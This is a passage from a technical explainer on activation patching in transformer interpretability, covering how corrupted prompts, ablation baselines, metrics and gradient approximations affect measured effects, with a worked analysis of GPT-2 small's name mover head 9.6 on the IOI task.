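Swapping names also hides the induction heads' effect. A name repeats in both prompts, so the heads' repetition signal is similar in both and patching it changes little. All four induction heads drop out of the top 26 in the noising ranking, including head 5.5, which ranks second when the corrupted prompt uses three unrelated names instead.

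The choice of which word to corrupt also matters. When Zhang and Nanda changed only the second "John", they detected one of the three name movers. When they changed "Mary" and the first "John" instead, almost every variant of the method detected all three. Changing the second "John" alters which name repeats, while changing the other two alters the names that the name movers copy.

Zhang and Nanda also added random noise to the embedding of the second "John", at three times the standard deviation of GPT-2's token embeddings. Duplicate-token head 0.10 then had a negative denoising effect, although it normally helps by signaling the repetition. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal processing. On clean prompts, the name movers give "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.58. With noise, they split their attention almost evenly between "Mary" (0.26) and "John" (0.21).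 Restoring the S-inhibition heads recovered the whole logit difference after a swap but only about half after noise.

These attention measurements are better evidence of disruption than the negative sign. Head 0.10 also has a slightly negative denoising effect (−0.012) with three-name prompts, which are ordinary text, although its noising effect there is +0.172. The sign could therefore come from the corrupted background rather than the noise.

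A researcher can detect this kind of dependence by repeating the experiment with a second type of corrupted prompt and reporting both noising and denoising effects. When the corrupted prompts swap names, reporting the typical size of the interaction on single pairs also helps, since averaging over pairs can cancel the interaction.

### Zero, mean and resample ablation

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared the ablation procedures of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. The studies differed in the replacement value, the token positions, and whether they ablated whole components or single connections, among other choices. Miller and colleagues conclude that a circuit's faithfulness score depends on these choices as well as on the circuit, because the ablation partly defines the task the circuit has to perform.

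Mean and resample ablation remove only the information that varies across the chosen prompts. If a head writes the same vector on every prompt, both leave that vector unchanged, while zero ablation removes it. This difference can reverse the sign of the measured effect even in a linear model, and curvature can also make mean and resample ablation give different results. Two hypothetical components, each with a scalar output h, show both problems.

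- **Component A** contributes h to the outcome. Its output is −1 on the clean prompt, and −2 and −4 on two other prompts.
- **Component B** contributes 4h − h². Its output is 3 on the clean prompt, and 1 and 3 on two other prompts.

| Replacement | Noising effect of A | Noising effect of B |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | −1 | +3 |
| Mean of the other prompts | +2 | −1 |
| Resample, averaged over the other prompts | +2 | 0 |

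Component A lowers the outcome on every prompt, but by less than usual on the clean prompt. It therefore looks harmful compared with no output and helpful compared with its typical output. Both results are correct because they use different baselines. Component B's mean output is 2, where the curve peaks, although B doesn't output 2 on any of these prompts.

In real models, the choice of replacement values may affect the size of an interaction more than its sign. Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured the cross-interactions between the first four MLP layers on the Greater-Than task, and each of the six pairs had the same sign under mean ablation as under resample ablation. The largest interactions changed by about a tenth, but the one between MLP2 and MLP3 fell from +0.134 to +0.087.

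Running zero, mean and resample ablation on the same component can show why their results disagree. If only zero ablation differs, the component probably has a large constant output. If mean ablation differs from the average of many resample ablations, the outcome must respond nonlinearly to the component, because the two would be equal if the response were linear.

### Too few prompts

An average effect can also have the wrong sign by chance. The noising effect of backup head 9.0 averages −0.024, and Vaidvanathan and colleagues' confidence interval implies a standard deviation of about 0.13 across prompt pairs. The negative sign is clear with 1,000 pairs, but with 20 the average would be positive about one time in five.

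Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, argue that a component's effect is a random variable that depends on the sampled prompts. They used exact patching on every connection in GPT-2 small with IOI prompts, so approximation error can't explain the variation they found. The effects varied widely, even among prompts from the same distribution.

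Choosing a circuit can amplify the variation, because a small change in a score can move a connection across the cutoff. Méloux and colleagues measure the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of connections they share by the number that appear in either one. If two circuits of 100 connections share 80, the overlap is 80/120, or 67%. They found large differences between circuits when they changed the data or the search settings.

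They recommend the bootstrap, which requires no new prompts. The researcher draws many datasets of the original size from the existing prompts, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the effect or the circuit each time. Méloux and colleagues use 100 such datasets. If the sign of an effect often changes between datasets, the original sample was too small to establish the sign. The bootstrap can't detect a bias that all the prompts share, such as the missing repetition signal in swapped IOI pairs.

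### The metric

A single patched run can look harmful on one metric and helpful on another. Suppose the model chooses between "Mary", "John" and "the", and noising a component changes the logits as follows:

| | "Mary" | "John" | "the" | Logit difference | Probability of "Mary" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 47% |
| Noised run | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 67% |

The noising effect is +1 in logit difference but −20 percentage points in probability. The component helps the model choose "Mary" over "John", but it also promotes "the", which competes with both names and isn't included in the logit difference.

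The choice of metric can also change where a computation appears to happen. Zhang and Nanda patched MLP layers in GPT-2 XL on prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", using noise to corrupt the landmark's name. The effects at the last token of the name were 1.74 times as large as those at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 0.77 times as large when measured by logit difference, so the order reversed.

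Probability is especially unreliable for finding suppressors because it can't fall below zero. With swapped names, the corrupted run gives "Mary" an average probability of only 0.03, so a harmful head's denoising effect can't be lower than −0.03. Negative name mover 11.10 scored −0.022, just short of Zhang and Nanda's detection threshold of about −0.027. With three unrelated names, the starting probability was 0.0005, and probability detected neither negative name mover, though the logit difference could still detect them.

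Noising has the opposite limit. If the clean run already gives the right answer a probability of 0.99, removing a suppressor can add at most 0.01.

KL divergence between a clean run and a noised one measures only how far apart the two distributions are, so it can't show whether noising raised or lowered the probability of the right answer. For example, if the model is choosing between two words and the right one has a clean probability of 80%, raising it to 90% and lowering it to 66.5% both give a divergence of about 0.04. For denoising, Zhang and Nanda subtract the patched run's divergence from the corrupted run's. This score can be positive or negative, but its sign shows whether the patch moved the output closer to the clean distribution, not whether it helped the right answer. If the right answer's probability is 80% in the clean run, 60% in the corrupted run and 99% in the denoised run,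 the score is negative even though the probability rose by 39 percentage points.

Dividing by the total effect creates another problem when that effect is small. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a patch that lowers a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025. The log-odds fall from about 0.02 to 0.01, so a normalized metric shows a 50% loss although the model's behavior has barely changed.

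Averaging such ratios can reverse the sign. Suppose a component has an effect of +0.2 on each of two prompt pairs, whose total effects are 2 and −0.1. The ratios are 0.1 and −2, and their average is −0.95. Dividing the summed component effects by the summed total effects gives 0.4/1.9, or about +0.21.

Researchers can catch these problems by reporting the unnormalized effects and the separate logits of the right and wrong answers alongside the main metric. If probability and logit difference disagree, they can check whether a third word gained or lost probability. The logit difference is still usually the best main metric.

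### Patches that activate dormant pathways

A patch can also put the network in a state that no prompt would produce, and the resulting effect may be poor evidence of what the network normally does. This risk is greater when a researcher patches only one direction within a component's activation, because the rest of the activation still comes from the original prompt.

Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, demonstrate the problem with a small linear network. In the version that Wu and colleagues use, an input x produces three hidden units and one output:

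hidden units = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × unit 1 + 2 × unit 2 + 1 × unit 3 = x

Only unit 3 normally carries x to the output. Unit 1 also contains x, but the output ignores it. Unit 2 is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but never varies on real inputs. To patch along a direction v of length 1, the researcher replaces only the activation's component along v:

patched activation = original activation + (source projection − original projection) × v

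Suppose the original input is 1 and the source input is 5.

| What the researcher patches | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Unit 1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Units 1 and 2 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The diagonal direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The diagonal patch uses the difference in unit 1 to activate unit 2, which produces exactly the output expected from a direction that encodes x. Patching units 1 and 2 completely has no effect, because unit 2 then keeps its normal value of 0.

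Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small when they looked for where the model represents the order of the two names in an IOI sentence. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching it produces a chosen change in the output. A successful patch between sentences with opposite name orders should make the model favor the subject. They compared directions in the layer 8 MLP with directions in the residual stream after that layer.

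| What they patched | Logit difference lost: MLP | Logit difference lost: residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The trained direction without the part that later weights ignore | 13.5% | 127.5% |

In the MLP, the trained direction and the whole activation have effects of opposite sign. Most of the direction's effect depends on a component that the layer's output weights map to zero, just as the diagonal patch depends on unit 1. The residual stream results are much more consistent.

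The whole-layer result alone would not prove an illusion, because two real contributions within the layer could cancel. But Makelov and colleagues found that the layer's output hardly depends on name order normally and does depend on it after the patch. They also found an effective direction after replacing the layer's weights with random ones. They expect such directions to be common in MLP layers between two communicating components, because these layers receive the relevant information and can write to the same part of the residual stream.

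#### Is it an illusion?

Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion" and regard these directions as facts about how networks represent information. They argue that a real feature will usually vary partly in directions that later weights ignore, so removing that part is a bad test. In the small network, unit 3 is the correct answer. Patching it gives an output of 5, but only 1.8 after they remove the ignored part.

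This counterexample depends on the length of the remaining vector. The part of unit 3's direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2), which is shorter than 1. If the researcher rescales it to length 1, as the patching formula requires, the hidden units become (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5 again, so unit 3 passes the test. The misleading diagonal direction also passes, because the network has a single output, which only one direction affects. The small network therefore can't show whether the test works in GPT-2.

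Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are stronger. The MLP direction reversed the model's preference on only 4.2% of prompts, and Wu and colleagues interpret this as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues reply that a single component shouldn't be expected to reverse many predictions, since four heads write the position signal. In a second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may only reproduce that one answer.

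The two groups mostly disagree about what a patching result should explain. Patching the MLP direction shows that the network can use this pathway, but not that it does so on ordinary IOI sentences, which a claim about the mechanism requires. Researchers can test whether it does by patching the whole component as well as the direction, and by checking whether the pathway is active without a patch.

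### Harmless and harmful departures from normal activations

*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that partial patching generally produces unusual activations. For example, if a network's two-dimensional activations always lie within a circle of radius 1, combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) produces (1, 1), which is outside the circle. The paper also reports unusual activations in practice with three common methods, including distributed alignment search.

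Some departures don't affect the output because later layers don't use the unusual part of the activation, though they could still mislead a researcher who studies the steps in between. Other departures activate units that are normally inactive. In one of Grant and colleagues' examples, a network assigns an input to class A if the sum of three hidden units is positive. The researcher adds the average difference between the two classes to a class B activation, which changes the decision to A as intended. But in one of the two cases, the only active unit is one that is inactive on every natural input from either class, so the network doesn't reach the decision the way it normally would.

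The same patch can then have a different effect in another context. When Grant and colleagues add a layer and a context value to this network, it assigns the patched input to class A if the context value is below 0.75 and to class C if it is above. Without the patch, a context value below 1 never produces class C. A researcher could mistake this switch for effect modification in the normal network.

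They suggest checking which units a patch activates, or moving the patched activation to the nearest mixture of natural ones and testing whether the effect survives. In their example, the effect disappears. However, the nearest mixture is the average of the two natural class A activations, and the network does not classify this average as A either. Checking which units the patch activates is more informative here, because a mixture of natural activations can itself be unnatural.

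Grant and colleagues also trained the search for directions to keep patched activations close to natural ones. On synthetic data, this reduced a measure of the distance between the patched and natural distributions from 0.032 to 0.007 without lowering accuracy. They caution that a smaller distance reduces the risk of activating hidden pathways but does not eliminate it.

### Gradient estimates

Attribution patching can give a negative effect where exact patching would give a positive one, because it relies on the slope of the outcome in the clean run, where the response may have saturated.

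Suppose a component's output h is 4 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the outcome is:

Y = 4 × min(h, 1) − 0.25h

Increasing h helps until h reaches 1. Beyond that, the first term stops growing, and further increases do slight harm. The clean outcome is 4 − 1 = 3 and the noised outcome is 0, so the true noising effect is +3. But the slope at h = 4 is −0.25, so the estimate is 4 × (−0.25) = −1.

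Méloux and colleagues compare several methods that use more than one slope. Their "clean-corrupted" method averages the slopes at the two ends, while integrated gradients averages the slopes at several points in between.

| Method | Average slope | Estimated noising effect |
|---|---|---|
| Clean slope only | −0.25 | −1 |
| Average of the clean and corrupted slopes | 1.75 | 7 |
| Average at h = 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5 | 0.75 | 3 |

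Averaging the slopes at the two ends gives the right sign but an estimate more than twice the true effect. The four intermediate points happen to give the exact answer, but other cases may need more. This calculation changes only h. Another version of integrated gradients moves gradually from the clean input to the corrupted one. This also changes the bypass, so the estimate may differ from the noising effect even with many points.

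GradDrop addresses cancellation between paths, so it would not correct a saturated slope along a single path. The most reliable check is to run exact patching on every component whose sign matters to the conclusion, which is usually feasible for a few components.

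## Which patching results support which claims about mechanism

Researchers use patching results to support claims of very different strength. For example, we can safely conclude from name mover 9.6's noising effect of −0.473 that the head changes the logit difference on IOI prompts, but it would be a mistake to conclude that it works against the right answer.

### Seven claims and their evidence

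| Claim | Evidence required | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The component affects this output on these prompts | A noising or denoising effect clearly different from zero, which survives new pairings of prompts | Both effects are near zero on almost every prompt pair |
| It is needed | Noising lowers the outcome, and does less damage to a control task | Noising leaves the outcome unchanged or raises it |
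| It is enough | Denoising restores most of the total effect | Denoising restores little |
| It promotes or opposes the answer | The effect along a stated route, such as the direct path to the logits, has the claimed sign | The effect along that route has the opposite sign |
| It performs a named function | Correct predictions on inputs that separate this function from its rivals, with support from the weights | The component does the same thing when the condition that defines the function is absent |
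| The circuit is complete | The circuit and the full model behave alike whichever parts of the circuit a researcher removes from both | One set of removals makes them behave differently |
| Changing it will change behavior in use | A trial of the actual change on realistic inputs, including its side effects | The behavior persists, or unrelated abilities suffer |

Claims further down the table generally need more evidence, but they don't imply the claims above them. For example, head 9.6 promotes "Mary" along its direct path, but the head isn't necessary, because the model does better when the head takes its corrupted value.

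Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a patching result applies only to the distribution of prompts used to obtain it. The result also depends on how prompts are paired within that distribution. In *Gathered, Not Admitted*, Mazaheri (2026) patched 42 components of the language model Qwen3.6-27B on an object-tracking task and repeated the experiment with four random assignments of source prompts. The four runs yielded 21, 19, 15 and 23 significant components, but only 14 components were significant in all four. Most of the unstable results were tiny effects of individual heads.

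**Necessity.** A fall in the outcome after an ablation could reflect general damage to the model, so a control task is useful. When Mazaheri replaced the residual stream at layer 39 with an average value, the model's accuracy at naming a passage's language fell from 98% to 38%, but its accuracy at detecting whether the passage contained a question mark rose by 8 percentage points. The ablation therefore removed something specific to naming the language.

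Whether a head is necessary also depends on what else is intact, so a head that isn't needed on its own can belong to a group that is. Gong and colleagues found that ablating GPT-2 small's three name movers together with the eight backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' separate effects.

**Sufficiency.** Noising all the heads in the IOI experiments reproduces the corrupted prompt's output, so the fall of 3.68 is the total effect. Denoising name mover 9.9 alone restores 70% of it, 9.6 restores 29% and 10.0 restores 22%. These percentages add up to more than 100%, so they can't be separate shares of the effect. Denoising a head also brings in the results of what earlier components computed on the clean prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore describe a set of components that restores the behavior as a cross-section of the circuit, which can leave out all the earlier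 steps.

They also warn that a patch can raise the logit difference by damaging the model. If the corrupted run strongly favors the wrong answer, any disruption that makes the prediction less certain will look like a partial restoration. Checking the two logits separately would reveal this. The problem is less likely with three-name prompts, which do little to push the model toward either "Mary" or "John".

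**Direction.** A sign is meaningful only for a stated route, because a component's direct effect can oppose its influence through later layers.

A researcher can't simply infer the direction of a component's overall effect from a chain of local results. Mueller illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls toward a hiker, the hiker ducks because of it, and ducking saves the hiker's life, but the boulder did not help the hiker survive. Similarly, head A can activate head B, and head B can raise the right answer's logit, while A's overall effect is zero because A also lowers that logit by another route.

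Wang and colleagues give a good example of patching evidence for a specific function. The duplicate-token and induction heads could send the S-inhibition heads either the name that occurs twice or the position of its first occurrence. To test which, the researchers patched in the duplicate-token and induction heads' outputs from sentences where only one of the two had changed. Changing only the position produced at least 88% of the fall they got from patching the S-inhibition heads. Changing only the name produced less than 8%, so the duplicate-token and induction heads evidently transmit the position.

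A single function can also explain apparently different behaviors. McDougall and colleagues measured how strongly each head in GPT-2 small suppresses the expected token on two tasks, IOI and the continuation of repeated sequences of random tokens. Head 10.7 scored highest on both. The label "negative name mover" is therefore too narrow, since random tokens are not names.

Measuring how patching changes the final answer may not show how a function arises, because the earlier steps can have little effect on the answer. In a small Pythia model, researchers had found a feature that promotes the next number in a list, but nothing in their circuit led into it. Mueller instead measured effects on the feature's own activation and found a sequence of earlier features that detect individual numbers, then lists of numbers, then increasing lists.

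**Completeness.** Wang and colleagues test a circuit by removing the same set of heads, K, from the circuit and from the full model:

incompleteness for K = |outcome of the circuit without K − outcome of the full model without K|

A complete circuit would have a low score for every possible K. The IOI circuit, the best-documented circuit in a language model, fails this test. Its scores were low when K was a random set or one of the seven groups of heads, but when the researchers built K one head at a time to maximize the score, it reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's normal logit difference.

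The circuit does much better on faithfulness, keeping 87% of the logit difference when everything outside it is ablated. (The lower figure of 61% comes from noising whole heads, while Wang and colleagues used mean ablation and chose which token positions to keep for each head.) A simpler circuit without the backup or negative name movers came closer to the full model's logit difference, with a gap of 0.1 instead of 0.46, but its incompleteness was easier to show.

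Wang and colleagues used the circuit to predict a failure. If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. They inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, and the share of cases where the model gave "John" a higher probability than "Mary" rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead, the share was 0.4%, so adding a sentence was not enough to cause the errors. They acknowledge that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit, and that they don't fully understand what the heads do on the new sentences.

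Predicting a failure is easier than fixing one. Mueller cites a finding by Peter Hase and colleagues that the places where causal methods locate a behavior are not necessarily the best places to edit a model's parameters. Researchers therefore have to test an edit before they can claim it will work.

### Readouts and use

Researchers sometimes measure whether a patch changes what they can read from the model's activations, instead of measuring the patch's effect on the output. Mazaheri tested how well such a change predicts the effect on the model's answer.

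Each prompt contained a table pairing four languages with symbols, followed by a short passage. The model had to give the symbol for the passage's language. Mazaheri patched in activations from a prompt with a passage in another language. If a patch carried information about that language and the model used it, the model should answer with that language's symbol from the table in its own prompt. That symbol did not appear in the source prompt, so the model could not copy it from there.

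The readout was a Jacobian lens, which uses an average linear map from a middle layer to the final layer to estimate which words the middle-layer activations favor. Mazaheri measured how far the patched-in language's name rose in the lens's ranking of words, and how much the patch raised the score of that language's symbol relative to the other wrong symbols.

Replacing the whole residual stream, the attention layer's output, or one attention head's output at layer 39 had nearly the same effect on the readout. Each patch moved the language's name up the ranking by a factor of roughly 40 to 70, and the three shifts were within 12% of one another on the logarithmic scale that Mazaheri used. But the patches' effects on the answer differed by up to a factor of 7.4. The residual stream patch raised the symbol's relative score by 2.56, and the other two raised it by 0.44 and 0.35. The residual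 stream patch changed the answer to the predicted symbol in 29 of 80 cases, the attention layer patch in one, and the single-head patch in none.

Removing the direction that the lens associates with the patched-in language reduced the rate of predicted answers by 19% to 46%, while removing a random direction of matched size had no effect. So the model uses some of what the lens detects, but the size of a readout shift is a poor guide to how much it uses.

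Being able to decode information from a component is even weaker evidence that the information affects the answer. A linear classifier could identify the passage's language even when the question was whether it contained a question mark, which doesn't require knowing the language. To claim an effect on the answer, a researcher has to measure the answer.

### A diagnosis of head 9.6

Head 9.6 ranks second of GPT-2 small's 144 heads by denoising effect (+1.085) and 142nd by noising effect (−0.473). Vaidvanathan and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval of ±0.029 for the noising effect, so chance is unlikely to explain the negative average. Several explanations remain, and more than one could be true.

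| Explanation | Distinguishing prediction | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression: the head writes against "Mary" | Noising only its direct path to the logits raises the outcome | Contradicted |
| Overcompensation by later heads | Noising lowers the outcome when later heads are frozen | Supported with all later heads frozen; untested for particular heads |
| Dependence on another head, such as 10.7 | The effect becomes positive after that head is noised | Indirect support from the name movers as a group |
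| Dependence on the prompt | The effect is negative on one kind of prompt and positive on another | Untested |
| Measurement artifact | The sign changes with another corrupted prompt, replacement value or metric | Untested for this head |

#### Suppression

Head 9.6 doesn't suppress the correct answer. The most direct evidence is that the logit difference fell sharply when Wang and colleagues noised only the head's direct path to the logits. The head also has a positive denoising effect and passed the copying test, both of which count against suppression.

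#### Freezing later heads

The same path patching experiment helps locate the reversal. It let the corrupted value pass through the residual stream and the MLP layers, but not through other attention heads. This is equivalent to noising head 9.6 while freezing every later head at its clean output. The outcome fell with the later heads frozen, but it rises when their outputs can change, so those changes must cause the reversal.

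This also means the rescaling Rushing and Nanda measured can't be the sole cause, because the outcome still fell in Wang and colleagues' experiment even though the final normalization and the MLP layers could still change in response.

Wang and colleagues patched only the last position in the sentence, while Vaidvanathan and colleagues patched all positions, at least in their group experiments. Part of the negative effect could therefore come from what head 9.6 writes at earlier positions. Noising the head at only the last position, on the same prompts, would show whether it does.

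#### Which later heads?

The main candidate is head 10.7, whose copy suppression weakens when the name movers predict "Mary" less strongly. McDougall and colleagues broke down head 10.7's preference for attending to "Mary" over "John" and found that heads 9.6 and 9.9 contributed most to it. When they replaced the name movers' input to the negative heads with values from three-name prompts, the negative heads' preference for "Mary" almost disappeared. The difference in attention was 0.08 for head 10.7 and 0.0006 for head 11.10.

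The published group results support the same conclusion. Head 10.7 has a cross-interaction of +1.52 with the three name movers together, so noising them must do 1.52 more damage if head 10.7 already has its corrupted value. The cross-interactions for backup heads 11.2 and 10.2 are only 0.60 and 0.26.

Head 10.7 is unlikely to be the only head involved. McDougall and colleagues ablated the two name movers in layer 9 and measured how much more each later component then contributed to the logit difference. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total increase, and other components accounted for the rest.

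It still isn't obvious why the compensation for head 9.6 exceeds the loss. The head may influence 10.7 more than its contribution to the "Mary" logit would suggest. McDougall and colleagues split each name mover's influence on 10.7's attention into a part along the direction that predicts "Mary" and a part along all other directions. The second part was slightly larger for both 9.6 and 9.9. Losing 9.6 could then weaken 10.7's suppression of "Mary" by more than 9.6 was adding to its logit. Nobody has published a test of this explanation.

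The most direct test would be to noise head 9.6 while freezing only head 10.7 at its clean output. If the effect became positive, 10.7's response would be necessary for the reversal. Repeating this with head 11.10, and then with the backups, would show whether their responses are also necessary. Joint ablation provides another check, because if head 10.7 is responsible, noising it first should also make the effect of noising 9.6 positive.

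Ablating the three name movers together can't replace these tests. Their separate noising effects add up to +0.20, and Wang and colleagues found a 5% fall, or about 0.18, for the group. You can't tell from such a small total that one of the three has a clearly negative effect.

#### Signs on individual prompts

The confidence interval implies a standard deviation of about 0.47 across prompt pairs, almost the same size as the average effect. If the effects were normally distributed, noising head 9.6 would lower the outcome on about one pair in six, and the head's effect would be negative on most prompts. But an effect of −0.95 on half of the pairs and zero on the rest would give the same average and standard deviation, and there would then be two kinds of prompt to explain.

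Publishing the share of pairs with each sign would help distinguish these cases. A researcher could then compare sentence templates, or sentences that mention "Mary" first with those that mention "John" first. If the sign varied with one of these features, the next step would be to change that feature alone.

#### Another corrupted prompt

On a three-name prompt, head 9.6 probably copies one of the new names. Noising it therefore removes support for "Mary" and also adds support for a name such as "Alice", which could affect later heads. Mean ablation would weaken the support for any single new name, and a corrupted prompt that replaces only "Mary" would leave more of the sentence unchanged. If the effect stayed negative under both, the choice of replacement would be unlikely to explain it.

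Swapped names suit this check only if the researcher reports the effect for each pair, because averaging over a balanced set hides any difference between noising and denoising.

The published data justify the claim that head 9.6 promotes "Mary" directly and that later heads reverse its overall effect on these prompts, but they aren't yet enough to attribute the reversal to head 10.7.

### Should researchers remove the interaction?

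Noising head 9.6 gives a negative effect, while denoising it gives a positive one, and the average of the two is also positive (+0.306). These differences come from the mediated interaction, and researchers disagree about how to treat it.

#### Assuming it is zero

In their 2020 study of gender bias, Vig and colleagues assumed no interaction. This makes the analysis much simpler, since the direct and indirect effects then add up to the total effect. The assumption was also a reasonable approximation for their data, because noising and denoising gave similar results for attention heads.

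The drawback is that a reader can't tell when the assumption fails. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found only moderate agreement between the noising and denoising rankings on gender bias prompts in GPT-2 small, and a rank correlation of 0.10 on the Greater-Than task in GPT-2 XL. The first result doesn't necessarily contradict Vig and colleagues, because a rank correlation depends partly on the order of heads whose effects are all close to zero. But checking the assumption takes only one more patched run per component and prompt pair, so there is little reason to rely on it.

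#### Keeping it as a diagnostic

Vaidvanathan and colleagues want researchers to measure and report the interaction. Their best argument is that removing it discards real parts of the mechanism, such as the induction heads' contribution to the IOI task. A large interaction also indicates that a conclusion about a component depends on the state of the rest of the model.

Interactions are difficult to interpret. Vaidvanathan and colleagues could connect them to functions in the IOI circuit because Wang and colleagues had already identified the heads' roles by ablating them in groups. They acknowledge that the circuit is unusually modular. When a function is spread over many components, each component's interaction mixes several relationships. For a new behavior, interactions can show which components to investigate but usually not what those components do.

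#### Blocking it

Path patching and witness pinning stop later components from responding. Head 9.6 then has the positive effect we would expect from its weights, but these methods also hide heads that work through later ones, such as the S-inhibition heads.

#### Averaging over it

Interventional indirect effects, which the statisticians Stijn Vansteelandt and Rhian Daniel extended to several mediators in 2017, are defined using random draws instead of matched values. To measure the effect through one mediator, a researcher draws its value at random from those that occur under treatment, then from those that occur without treatment, and compares the average outcomes. The other mediators also take randomly drawn values, so the result averages over their states.

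The main advantage is that, like the interventional direct effect, the method avoids the untestable cross-world condition. It also doesn't require anyone to know the causal order of the mediators. The total effect still splits into parts:

total effect = direct effect + sum of the indirect effects through each mediator + remainder

The remainder contains what the separate effects miss. Suppose the outcome is the product of two components that can each be 0 or 1. On clean prompts, both are 1 half of the time and both are 0 otherwise. On corrupted prompts, one is 1 and the other is 0, with either arrangement equally likely. The average outcome is 0.5 on clean prompts and 0 on corrupted ones. But each component is 1 half of the time in both conditions, so drawing its value separately makes no difference. Both indirect effects are therefore zero, and the remainder is the full difference of 0.5.

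Random draws can also create an effect that no individual case has. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of prompt pair:

- In the first kind, the component is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, but later layers ignore it.
- In the second kind, later layers add twice the component's value to the outcome, but the component is 0 on both prompts.

Ordinary patching has no effect on either kind of pair. If the researcher instead draws the component's value from all the clean prompts, it averages 0.5, which adds an average of 1 to the outcome for pairs of the second kind. Drawing the value from the corrupted prompts adds nothing. Averaged over both kinds, the interventional indirect effect is 0.5, although the prompt never affects the outcome through this component. Drawing only from prompts of the same kind would fix this, but the researcher would have to know which differences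 between prompts matter.

These effects don't preserve the link between a component's value and the prompt that produced it, but a researcher who can run both prompts doesn't need to lose that link.

#### Training it away

Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, instead use interventional effects to train a network so that its explanations match the causes of its output. Without such training, a bird classifier might report "red plumage" for every cardinal when its prediction depends on the crest.

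Their method keeps an existing network fixed and adds two new parts. One converts the network's last hidden layer into a separate vector for each concept, and the other computes the output from these vectors alone. The input can't reach the output by any other route, so there is no direct effect. The training then adds three main requirements:

- **Necessity:** switching on an absent concept should not change the output.
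- **Sufficiency:** the separate contributions of the concepts that are present should add up to the correct output.
- **Independence:** the contributions of all the concepts should add up to their joint effect.

The independence requirement constrains only the sum of the interactions on each input. With three or more concepts, the requirement can be met because a positive interaction cancels a negative one. Meeting it therefore doesn't guarantee that a user can read each concept's contribution without considering the others.

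The necessity requirement even favors one form of interaction. In the driving task, the concept "right" should produce a right turn when it is the only concept present, but switching it on should change nothing when the input calls for a left turn. The effect of "right" must then depend on the input or on whether "left" is present, unless the vector inserted in the left-turn case differs from the usual one.

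The results also describe the new parts rather than the original network. Rountree and colleagues say explicitly that they measure the effects of the concept vectors on the new output. Training can therefore produce a model that is easier to explain, but it doesn't show whether the original model's components interact.
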